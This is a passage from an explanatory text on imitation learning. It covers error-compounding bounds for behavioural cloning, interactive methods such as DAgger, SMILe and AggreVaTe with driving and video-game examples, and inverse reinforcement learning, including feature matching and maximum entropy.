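For a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.014R. If each of 1,000 steps can contribute at most 1 to R, this guarantees a gap of at most about 14. Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, so the proofs replace log|Π| with other measures of complexity. For a simple class of policies with d adjustable numbers, the squared distance is of order d/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network with billions of weights and only thousands of demonstrations, d/N is too large to give a useful bound, but the theorem still shows how the gap depends on T.

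### How this fits with T²ε

The quadratic bound is still correct. The older analysis first bounds the average error per step, ε, by about log(|Π|/δ)/N, and then multiplies that bound by T². Each part of this analysis can be tight in some problem, but under the conditions above, both cannot be tight in the same problem.

Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on at least one step in 2% of the expert's runs, and each run has 1,000 steps. If each of those runs contains a single disagreement, ε is 0.00002 and T²ε is 20. The new bound, Rρ, is also 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. If the learner instead disagrees at every step of those runs, ε is 0.02 and T²ε is 20,000, far above the maximum possible cost of 1,000. The gap is still at most 20, because 98% of runs contain no disagreement.

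When disagreements are scattered across runs, the per-step error must fall as runs get longer, because ρ stays below the same limit. When they are concentrated in a few runs, the per-step error need not fall, but the quadratic bound overstates the resulting cost. The table of driving costs in the previous section held ε fixed as T grew, whereas the new result applies to training on demonstrations as long as the task.

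### Interaction does not help in general

Foster and colleagues also prove that, when costs can occur at every step, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order T/N across all problems of this kind, even if it can query the expert and knows the dynamics. This holds even when the expert could recover from any single mistake at an added cost of only 1.

A driving example gives the same rate. Suppose one drive in N is entirely in snow, and Π contains two policies that differ only in snow. For large N, the chance that N demonstrations include no snow is about 37%. The learner must then guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses 1 at every step of each snowy drive. The expected gap is about 0.37 × ½ × T/N, or 0.18T/N. Asking the expert during N practice drives would not help, because snow is just as rare in those.

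Interaction can still help in some problems, and Foster and colleagues expect it to help in practice. In one example they construct, the expert's first action is random and very hard to imitate, but the next action can correct any mistake, so an interactive learner needs to learn only the correction. In another, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is following, so a learner that deliberately goes there can identify the policy quickly. They describe both examples as somewhat contrived.

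### When the quadratic rate returns

The guarantee avoids the quadratic penalty only if log|Π| does not grow with T. This is plausible when the policy uses the same network at every step, as most robot policies and language models do. If the learner has separate parameters for each step, it must learn T policies, and log|Π| grows in proportion to T. The table shows how the gap grows for a deterministic expert, ignoring constants. L is log|Π| when the steps share parameters, and L₁ is the same quantity for a single step when they do not.

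| Cost structure | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty for failure (R = 1) | L/N | T · L₁/N |
| A cost at every step (R = T) | T · L/N | T² · L₁/N |

The bottom right entry is the problem Rajaraman and colleagues studied, with a small number of states |S| and an expert who may act differently in the same state at different times. In their analysis of cloning for a deterministic expert, a state that occurs with probability p at a given step is missing from all N demonstrations at that step with probability (1 − p)^N. It therefore adds p(1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/N, to the expected error. Summing over the states gives an error of at most |S|/N per step, and the quadratic bound turns this into a gap of order |S|T²/N, the worst-case limit given in the previous section.

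If the expert instead uses the same rule at every step, log|Π| is |S| times the logarithm of the number of actions, however long the task is. Foster and colleagues' result then gives a gap that grows only in proportion to T. The growth is slower because the learner can assume the rule doesn't change, and so can apply evidence from one step to all the others.

With separate parameters, interaction can help when mistakes are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues show that a log-loss version of DAgger then replaces R in the guarantee with the recoverability constant u, the most that one wrong action can add to total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. Knowing the dynamics can also help. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that uses this knowledge to reduce the gap to order |S|T^(3/2)/N.

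### Experts who vary, and imperfect training

Experts who choose at random are harder to imitate in theory. For them, Foster and colleagues prove a gap of order

√(σ² · log|Π|/N) + R · log N · log|Π|/N,

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected total cost. It is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for one who varies only between equally good actions. In the worst case it is as large as R². If every step can have a cost, a fixed level of accuracy can then require a number of demonstrations proportional to T², even with shared parameters. Interactive methods face the same lower bound. The requirement returns to order T if no single action changes the expected future cost by more than a fixed amount.

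Rajaraman and colleagues proved a bound with a better dependence on N for small discrete problems. Their policy copies the expert's observed action frequencies, as minimizing log loss does in this setting, and its expected gap is of order |S|T² · log N/N even for stochastic experts. Foster and colleagues think this faster rate is specific to problems small enough to tabulate.

The guarantees also assume that training finds the best policy in Π. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) objects that nobody can guarantee this for neural networks, whose training objectives are non-convex. Foster and colleagues do allow for imperfect training, showing that if the average log loss *per demonstration* exceeds the minimum by e, the gap grows by order Re, which does not depend explicitly on T. But a demonstration's loss is the sum over its T steps, so if training instead leaves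 a fixed excess of e per decision, the excess per demonstration is Te and the extra gap can be of order RTe. If there is a cost at every step, R grows in proportion to T, and this becomes T²e. Optimisation error can therefore bring back the quadratic penalty, even if the average loss per token or motor command is low.

Realizability is an equally important condition, and it fails when the expert acts on information the learner lacks. Continuous actions, as in most robot control, need a separate analysis. The case for cloning also depends on whom the learner should match. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose every action has a probability η of being replaced by noise. Cloning can still match the noisy expert, but matching the expert without the noise requires a number of recordings that grows exponentially with T once η is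 greater than about 1/T. At η = 0.05, for example, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings are free of noise. If the noisy expert can label the learner's own states, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with T.

### Tests with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested their predictions by varying task length while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every length.

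In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's decisions.

In the text-generation test, by contrast, the gap between expert and learner grew with the length of the completion. Both were small versions of the language model GPT-2, and the task was to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the greater complexity of the longer task, which the theory allows for because log|Π| can grow. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights were larger for longer sequences, though weight size is only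 an indirect measure of complexity. In a simple driving game, where a car had to avoid obstacles, the gap and the weights also grew, but less.

The experiments show that copying errors need not compound with task length, but the conditions were favourable. Every expert was a neural network, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert, which ensured realizability, meaning that the learner could represent the expert's policy. Researchers cannot ensure this by design when the demonstrators are human.

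## The case for asking the expert about the learner's own states

The strongest guarantees for behavioural cloning apply when the learner reproduces the expert's runs almost perfectly. Interactive imitation learning assumes the learner will make mistakes, and trains it on the states those mistakes lead to. Bagnell compares this to learning to drive, where a beginner can't learn just by watching and has to take the wheel while an instructor corrects their errors.

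*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the same reason for rolling out the policy during training: the policy can then learn from the states it will face when it acts.

Labelling every possible state would also remove the mismatch, but Bagnell argues that the set of possible camera images is enormous and that Π may contain no policy that handles all of them. For example, a linear steering rule can do well on the images from one track but not on every possible image. A more realistic goal is good average performance on the states that do occur, but those states depend on the policy, which does not exist until training has produced it. Researchers found several ways to resolve this circular dependence around 2010.

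### One policy for each step

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, works through the run in order.

1. The expert takes the first action in many runs, and supervised learning on these examples gives a policy π₁ for step 1.
2. In new runs, π₁ takes the first action and the expert takes over. The expert's actions at step 2 are the training data for π₂.
3. π₁ and π₂ control the first two steps, the expert's next action trains π₃, and so on up to π_T.

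The state at step t depends only on earlier steps, whose policies are already fixed, so each policy trains on exactly the distribution of states it will encounter. If π₁ sometimes leaves the car too far to the right, the data for π₂ include that position and how the expert corrects it.

The drawback is that the method needs a separate policy for each decision. A 200-second drive with five decisions per second needs 1,000 policies, each with its own data, and what one policy learns about bends does not help the next. The trainer also cannot stop early, because the later steps would have no policy. The method does not work if the task has no fixed length.

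### Random mixtures of policies

Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) developed SEARN for language tasks in *Search-based Structured Prediction*. It trains policies that apply at every step. A typical task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, where each choice can depend on the labels before it. The initial policy reads the right answers from the training data. In each round, the program labels the sentences with its current policy, then tries every possible label at every position and lets the current policy finish the sentence. Each label's score is how much worse the finished result is than with the best alternative. A new classifier is trained on these scores. At every decision, the next policy uses this classifier with a small probability and the old policy otherwise.

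Control thus passes gradually from the initial policy to the learned classifiers, and the trainer finally removes the initial policy from the mixture. The small weight keeps the visited states from changing much between rounds. The proof uses a weight of 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds of training, so for T = 100 the weight is one in a million and training takes about nine million rounds. Daumé and colleagues consider these values pessimistic and choose the weights with held-out data instead. SEARN also needs a known loss function and a separate run for every candidate action, which is feasible for text but impractical for a car.

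Ross and Bagnell simplified the idea in SMILe, short for Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning. SMILe begins with the expert in full control. Each round trains a classifier on the expert's labels for the states that the current mixture visits, then moves a fraction α of the expert's remaining share of the decisions to that classifier. After n rounds, the expert's share is (1 − α)^n and the share of classifier i is α(1 − α)^(i−1). At the end, the trainer drops the expert and rescales the other shares to add up to 1. The guarantee requires α of order 1/T² and on the order of T² log T rounds.

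The oldest classifiers get the largest shares. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first classifier makes 11% of the decisions and the last makes 1.5%. The first is an ordinary clone, trained only on the expert's states. At five decisions per second, it would choose the car's action about once every two seconds. Ross and colleagues object that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable.

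### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single deterministic policy for all steps. It runs for K rounds.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the rollout policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run π_i for one or more runs of T steps and record every state it visits.
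4. Have the expert label every recorded state with the right action.
5. Add these pairs to D, and keep all the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂_{i+1} on the whole of D by supervised learning.
7. After the last round, compare the learned policies in validation runs and return the best one.

Trainers usually set β₁ to 1, so that the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Leaving the expert some control in the early rounds avoids labelling states that only a very poor policy would reach.

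When the learner is in control, the car follows the learner's action, and the expert's label is only added to the dataset. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, call this kind of labelling unnatural for people in time-sensitive tasks such as driving. In later "human-gated" variants of the method, the expert takes over the controls instead. The expert can also be a program. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, used optimisation solvers to label decisions about which physician should see which patient.

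Suppose an expert drives one lap and produces 1,000 labelled images, nearly all from the middle of the lane. Training on them gives π̂₂, the behavioural clone.

In round 2, π̂₂ drives. It turns too little at the first bend, which leaves the car 30 centimetres outside the expert's line. There π̂₂ steers 2 degrees left, while the expert, turning a wheel that is not connected to the car, supplies the label "8 degrees left". The car continues to the verge, where the expert's label is "20 degrees left". The lap adds another 1,000 images, perhaps 300 of them with the car out of position, and each has the expert's correction. The trainer fits π̂₃ to all 2,000 images.

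In round 3, π̂₃ drifts a little at the same bend but now steers back, too sharply, and heads for the inside kerb. Neither the expert nor the clone had produced this situation. The expert labels images of this situation with a gentle right turn, and π̂₄ trains on 3,000 images. These still include the images of the verge from round 2, although π̂₃ never went there, because without them π̂₄ could lose the ability to recover from the verge.

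### Why the old data stay in the dataset

Training can go wrong if each policy learns only from the states of the policy before it, though this might seem more efficient because those states are the most up to date. For example, an extremely crude controller might hold the steering wheel at one setting x, from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left), for the whole drive. If x is positive, the car ends up on the left verge, where the expert's label is −1. If x is negative, it ends up on the right verge, where the label is +1. At x = 0 it stays in the lane and the label is 0. Training minimises the squared difference between x and the labels, so the new setting is the average of the labels.

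| Round | Setting, latest data only | Loss | Setting, all data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If each policy is trained only on the latest data, it corrects the previous policy's error but makes the opposite one, so the car keeps swinging between the two verges. Training on all the data prevents this because the third policy has to fit the labels from both verges, which makes it drive straight.

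Ross and colleagues observed similar instability in the video game Super Mario Bros. with a version of SEARN that replaced the whole mixture with the newest classifier each round. The same version did about as well as DAgger at reading handwritten words. Each input in that task consisted of 128 pixels and only 26 features that encoded the previous predicted letter, so the policy had little influence on its own inputs, which makes oscillation less likely.

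### The reduction to online learning

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, the theory of making repeated decisions when the losses can change unpredictably. In each round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i and then receives a loss function ℓ_i. Its *average regret* after K rounds is

γ_K = (1/K) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − min_{π∈Π} (1/K) Σ_i ℓ_i(π).

Average regret is the learner's average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret goes to zero as K grows, whatever the sequence of losses.

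Ross and colleagues turn imitation into a problem of this kind by choosing the loss

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s∼d_{π_i}}[ℓ(s, π)].

The formula gives the loss of any policy π on states from the policy of round i. The state distribution is fixed within a round, so, unlike the original objective, each ℓ_i is convex in π whenever the surrogate loss is.

Training on the aggregated dataset selects the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far, a rule called *Follow-the-Leader* in online learning. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, the rule's average regret shrinks as 1/K, up to logarithmic factors. In the steering-wheel example, the average loss with all the data is 8/K from the third round on. The best fixed setting, x = 0, has an average loss of 2/K on the same labels, so the regret is 6/K. If the learner trains on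 only the latest data, its average loss stays at 4. The best fixed setting then has an average loss of 1 after any even number of rounds, so the regret is 3 however long training continues.

The rest of the proof is short. Let ε_K be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and suppose for simplicity that the learner has full control in every round. Then

min_i E_{s∼d_{π_i}}[ℓ(s, π_i)] ≤ (1/K) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) = ε_K + γ_K.

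The inequality holds because the smallest of K numbers is never more than their average, and the equality is the definition of regret. The left-hand side is the lowest loss that any policy in the sequence has on the states it visits itself. So if one policy in Π can fit the whole aggregated dataset well, at least one of the K policies must do well on its own states. As Bagnell puts it, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve, or training finds a policy that imitates well.

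When the expert shares control, the labelled states differ somewhat from those the learner would reach alone. Summed over all states, the difference between the two state distributions is at most 2Tβ_i. This bound is informative only once β_i is below 1/T, which happens in round 11 if β halves each round and T is 1,000.

With unlimited runs in each round, the theory requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, which reduces the regret to about 1/T per step and adds only a constant to the total cost. With a few runs per round, the basic proof requires a number of rounds proportional to T², though Ross and colleagues think strong convexity may reduce this to roughly T. Strong convexity is restrictive, however. According to Bagnell, formal results exist only for models such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, although the approach also works well in practice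 with other learners.

The guarantee can also be uninformative if no policy in Π fits the expert's labels. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) describes a variant for this case called coaching. The coach replaces the expert's action with a "hope action" that is nearly as good but easier for the learner. This action maximises λ · score(s, a) − C(s, a), where the score measures the learner's current preference for the action and λ sets how much weight the coach gives that preference.

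### Which policy to keep

The proof covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked at random from it at the start of each run, but not the last policy, which many practitioners keep. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, show that the last policy can be arbitrarily bad, even with aggregated data.

Their example has two steps and a controller that applies the same number x at both. The first action moves the system from 0 to θx, for a fixed number θ. At the second step, the right action equals the state, so the expert's label is θx. The cost is the squared difference between the state and the second action. When x = 0, the cost is zero, so Π contains a perfect policy.

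Suppose θ is 10 and training starts at x = 1. The first label is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. Its label is 100, so the next policy is x = 55, the average of 10 and 100. Its label is 550, and the average of all three labels is 220. Each new policy is worse than the one before. The formal guarantee doesn't help because ε_K is very large when no single number fits the labels 10, 100 and 550. If θ is below 1, the same procedure converges to zero.

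Aggregation therefore dampens swings only if changing the policy does not change the states too much. Cheng and Boots generalise this into a stability condition and show that regularisation can restore convergence when the condition is not met. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, point out that DAgger can be proved to converge if the state distribution is assumed to stay the same from round to round, but this assumption may not hold when the policy changes. Selecting the best policy by validation avoids the problem but requires extra runs. Bagnell finds that the last policy is usually good enough in practice.

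### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, the 3D racing game in which Bagnell's example of a cloned car kept leaving the track. The learner was again a linear rule. Five times per second, it set the steering from the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel version of the screen. A person labelled the frames. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled frames.

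| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No improvement from additional expert laps |
| SMILe, α = 0.1 | About two falls per lap after 20 rounds |
| DAgger, expert in control in round 1 only | Almost no falls after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

DAgger eliminated the falls with the same kind of linear rule, because its training laps included recoveries from errors, which the expert's laps lacked. The experiment shows that the learner can recover from errors, but it doesn't test driving on new roads because training and testing used the same track.

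In Super Mario Bros., Mario has to cross a stage while avoiding enemies and gaps. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future moves exactly. The learner used linear classifiers to choose among four buttons, based on 27,152 yes-or-no features of the recent screen images, its last six actions and Mario's condition. Each round added 5,000 labelled examples. The test stages were randomly generated.

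The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings did not show how to get free from right beside the obstacle. Additional recordings had the same gap, and performance stopped improving. The interactive methods also produced policies that got stuck, but the expert labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free.

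DAgger's best result, with β halving each round, was an average distance of 3,030 on stages averaging about 4,200 to 4,300 in length. When the expert had control only in the first round, the distance was 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that the early policies in that version filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in the same place, whereas an occasional expert action frees him and leads to more varied data. Too much expert control also hurt, since with β falling by only 10% per round, learning was much slower and performance was still improving after 20 rounds.

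The handwriting test used about 6,600 words, and its predictions depended much less on earlier ones. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which also used the classifier's own predictions as that input during training.

Fifteen or 20 rounds were enough in these tests, far fewer than the theory requires. But the conditions were favourable, because failures in a game are harmless and the planner in Super Mario Bros. could label as many states as needed. Gawas and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the patient assignment problem. More rounds helped mainly when the solver had used information about the future that the learner lacked, and one round was enough for the other solvers.

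### How much one mistake can cost

A low error rate on the learner's own states limits the number of mistakes, but the imitation gap also depends on how much each one costs. Let Q*_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the run if the system takes action a in state s and the expert controls every later step. The recoverability constant u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost, is the largest possible value of

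Q*_t(s, a) − Q*_t(s, π*)

over all actions, all steps and all states that the learner can reach.

Ross and colleagues derive a bound on the gap by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. For a drive with three steps, they would compare four ways of sharing control:

- expert, expert, expert
- learner, expert, expert
- learner, learner, expert
- learner, learner, learner

The first line has cost J(π*) and the last has cost J(π). The gap between them is a *telescoping* sum of the differences between neighbouring lines, because the costs in between cancel.

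Neighbouring lines differ only in who acts at one step t. The learner controls all earlier steps in both, so the state at step t has the distribution d_π^t in both. The expert controls all later steps in both. The difference is therefore the extra cost of the learner's action at step t, and for any T,

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_t E_{s∼d_π^t}[Q*_t(s, π) − Q*_t(s, π*)].

When the learner picks the expert's action, the term in brackets is zero. When it picks another action, the term is at most u. If the surrogate loss is the zero-one loss or an upper bound on it, the term for step t is at most u times the expected loss at that step. Adding up all T steps gives

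J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is the average loss on the learner's own states.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the gap is at most 0.5. The quadratic bound for cloning, T²ε, gives 10 for the same T and ε, but there ε is the loss on the *expert's* states. The learner's own states are more varied and may be harder to get right, so an interactive method may end up with a higher ε. In this example, ε could be 20 times as high, or 0.02, before the interactive bound reached 10.

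The bound does not specify how much data it takes to reach a given ε, so it is compatible with the result that interaction cannot in general reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

The size of u depends on the task. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because there are no more disagreements once the expert takes over. If the expert can return the car to its normal course within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. But if one wrong turn can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, u is of order T. The bound is then of order T²ε, which is no better than the bound for cloning.

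One dangerous state that the learner can reach is enough to make u this large. The telescoping sum is less pessimistic because it counts each mistake at its actual cost. A policy that makes all its mistakes on wide, empty roads can have a small gap even if there is a cliff elsewhere on the route. Mario can die in a single fall, but the clone typically failed by standing next to an obstacle, which the expert could easily correct.

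### Learning the cost of each action

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, which can lead it to choose the wrong policy. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. After a car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. Suppose one policy drives off the cliff at the first of 100 steps and agrees with the expert from then on, for an average zero-one loss of 0.01. Another policy stays on the road but makes five small, harmless deviations, for a loss of 0.05, so a trainer who looks only at agreement would choose the first policy.

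Their algorithm AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, learns from the terms of the telescoping sum directly. Each run produces one training example.

1. Run the current policy until a randomly chosen step t.
2. Try some action a in the state s that the system has reached.
3. Let the expert control the rest of the run, and record the total cost Q from step t to the end.
4. Add the example (s, t, a, Q) to the dataset.

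After a batch of runs, the trainer fits a new policy to all the examples collected so far. For example, it can train a model to predict Q from s, t and a, and have the policy choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. The recorded cost is very high for an action that sends the car over the cliff and almost zero for one that causes a slight wobble in the lane.

As the number of rounds grows, the imitation gap falls to at most Tε_class. Here ε_class is the average extra cost per decision, compared with the best available action, for the policy in Π that does best on the collected data. The constant u no longer appears because the costs already reflect how serious each mistake is. Cheng and Boots show that DAgger is the special case in which the only cost is the distance from the expert's action, and that the learner can outperform the expert if Π contains a policy whose actions have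 lower costs than the expert's.

AggreVaTe needs much more information than DAgger and gets fewer data points from each drive. In a drive of 1,000 steps, DAgger obtains up to 1,000 labels, while AggreVaTe obtains one cost. Someone also has to measure or estimate that cost, and not having to do so is one of the main attractions of imitation learning. The expert must also take over in whatever situation the trial action has created, which may be dangerous with a real car.

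The recorded costs can also be misleading, because they are the costs of having an expert drive the rest of the way. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert's cost is 10 on the narrow road and 15 on the safe road, and every policy in Π can drive the safe road but falls off the narrow one, at a cost of 100. AggreVaTe learns to take the narrow road because the expert's cost is lower there, so the learner falls off and incurs the cost of 100.

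SEARN in its original form would avoid this error because it completes each run with the current policy, so the cost of the narrow road would include the fall. But people usually run SEARN with the expert's costs as an approximation. Daumé and colleagues report that this works about as well as the full calculation on problems where the learner can achieve a low loss, which it can't on the narrow road.

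## The case for inferring the expert's objective

Cloning and interactive training both teach the learner what to do in particular states. The main argument for inferring the expert's objective instead is that an objective can be far more compact than the policy it produces and can apply in states that no demonstration covers.

An expert's objective can take far fewer numbers to describe than a policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh on a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them. A complete policy for this network needs a choice at the end of every segment for every destination. The paper instead describes the drivers' preferences with 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumes that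 each feature has the same weight for all destinations. With those weights, a planner can find a route between two places even if no driver in the data travelled between them.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) make the weaker claim that rewards are often more succinct than policies, especially in tasks that need planning. Keeping a car in its lane needs little planning, so a reward may not be much more succinct than a policy for that task. But if the car drifts onto the verge, a planner can use an objective that penalises being there to find a way back, without an expert demonstration of how to do so.

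### Two routes and a toll

Suppose a driver can get to work by route A, which takes 10 minutes, or by route B, which takes 6 minutes and has a toll. The driver always takes A. If avoiding the toll is worth m minutes to the driver, B is equivalent to a toll-free drive of 6 + m minutes. Choosing A therefore shows only that m is at least 4.

Roadworks then lengthen A to 13 minutes. The recordings contain no example of this situation, and they show the driver taking only A, so a clone trained on them has no example of the driver choosing B. With m known, we could work out that the driver should now switch to B if m is below 7 and stay on A if it is above 7. The objective is worth inferring because the best action can change even when the objective does not.

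However, the recordings fit both m = 5, which predicts B, and m = 8, which predicts A. Recording another thousand ordinary mornings would not show which value is right. Villin (2024) points out in conference slides that the reward estimate is not unique even with unlimited demonstrations. A morning with different conditions would help. For example, if the driver once paid the toll when A took 12 minutes, m is at most 6, and the prediction for the roadworks is B.

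### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

The problem of inferring an objective from behaviour predates the name "inverse reinforcement learning". According to the McGill slides, Kalman posed an inverse problem for control systems in 1964 and solved it for systems with one input. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem for decision processes and characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

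Suppose there are finitely many states and the cost of a step depends only on the state. Let c be the list of these costs, and V the list of expected total costs from each state onwards when the expert is in control, with discount factor γ. The total cost from a state is the cost of that state plus the discounted cost of what follows, so

V = c + γP*V, and therefore V = (I − γP*)⁻¹c,

where P* is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions and I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states with a lower V. In symbols, the condition is

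P*V ≤ P_aV in every state and for every action a,

where P_a holds the transition probabilities for action a. The cost of the current state drops out because it is the same for every action, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

These conditions are linear in c, so a computer can search for solutions efficiently. However, c = 0 is always a solution, because V is then zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Every policy is also optimal if all states have the same cost. In the toll example, let w_time be the cost of a minute and w_toll the cost of the toll. Choosing A requires only that w_toll ≥ 4w_time. This holds for a driver who cares about neither time nor tolls, and for one who dislikes tolls and is in no hurry.

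Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed rules for choosing among the solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes two. The first selects costs that make the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin, and limits the size of those costs. The second penalises large costs, with an adjustable strength λ.

These rules can determine the prediction even when the driver's behaviour is the same. If a minute has a cost of 1, the margin in favour of A is m − 4 and the penalty on the toll is λm, so the search maximises m − 4 − λm. If the analyst sets λ below 1, the best m is the largest the cap allows, and the prediction for the roadworks is A if the cap is above 7. If the analyst sets λ above 1, the best m is 4, the smallest that fits the recordings, and the prediction is B.

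Ramachandran and Amir instead combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. If every m between 0 and 12 is equally likely at first, the expert's choice of A rules out values below 4, and the chance that m exceeds 7 is then 5/8. The distribution includes the uncertainty that a single value of m would leave out, but it depends on the initial range.

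### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate the expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of k known features, C(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their unknown weights. For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The *feature expectations* of a policy are its average feature totals over a run,

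μ(π) = E_π[Σ_t φ(s_t)],

with later steps discounted if the task has no fixed end. The total cost is then J(π) = w · μ(π), and the imitation gap is

J(π) − J(π*) = w · (μ(π) − μ(π*)) ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖.

If the weights w have length at most 1 and the learner's and expert's feature expectations are within ε of each other, the gap in value between learner and expert is at most ε. This holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights. The comparison also reveals drift, because μ(π) comes from the learner's own runs. For example, if the learner's car spends a fifth of its time on the verge, its average features will differ visibly from the expert's.

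The algorithm works towards a match in rounds.

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, for any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the expert. This holds for the true weights, whatever they are. A person can test the policies and pick one, or a program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's.

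Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With an effective horizon T, a gap of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, the number is

N = (2kT²/ε²) · log(2k/δ).

For five features, a gap of a tenth of the maximum cost, and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5,300 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Halving the gap requires four times as many demonstrations.

The guarantee covers performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. In the toll example, the driver averages 10 minutes and no tolls. Once A takes 13 minutes, no policy can match those averages, so the prediction again depends on m.

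### Maximum entropy

Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, because many policies can have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues resolve it by choosing, among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, the one with the highest *entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference that the features do not require. When actions have predictable results, the solution has the form

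P(path) = e^(−w · f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) is the path's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7.

The maximum entropy model can fit the choices of an inconsistent expert. Suppose the driver takes A on 80% of ordinary mornings and pays the toll on the others. If every choice had to be optimal, m would have to be exactly 4 and the driver would be indifferent between the routes. Under the maximum entropy model, the driver prefers A, and w_toll − 4w_time = log 4, or about 1.39, gives the 80% rate.

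That is still one equation with two unknowns. The weights w_time = 1 and w_toll = 5.39 fit, and predict that the driver will take A on 17% of mornings during the roadworks. The weights w_time = 0.2 and w_toll = 2.19 fit equally well, but predict 69%. The principle of maximum entropy determines a unique distribution over paths for the conditions in the data, but more than one set of weights may produce that distribution.

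Observing the driver in other conditions can supply the missing equation. If the driver chooses A on 60% of mornings when it takes 12 minutes, the only solution is w_time = 0.49 and w_toll = 3.35, which predicts 48% during the roadworks. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows for this kind of model in general that demonstrations of the same objective in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

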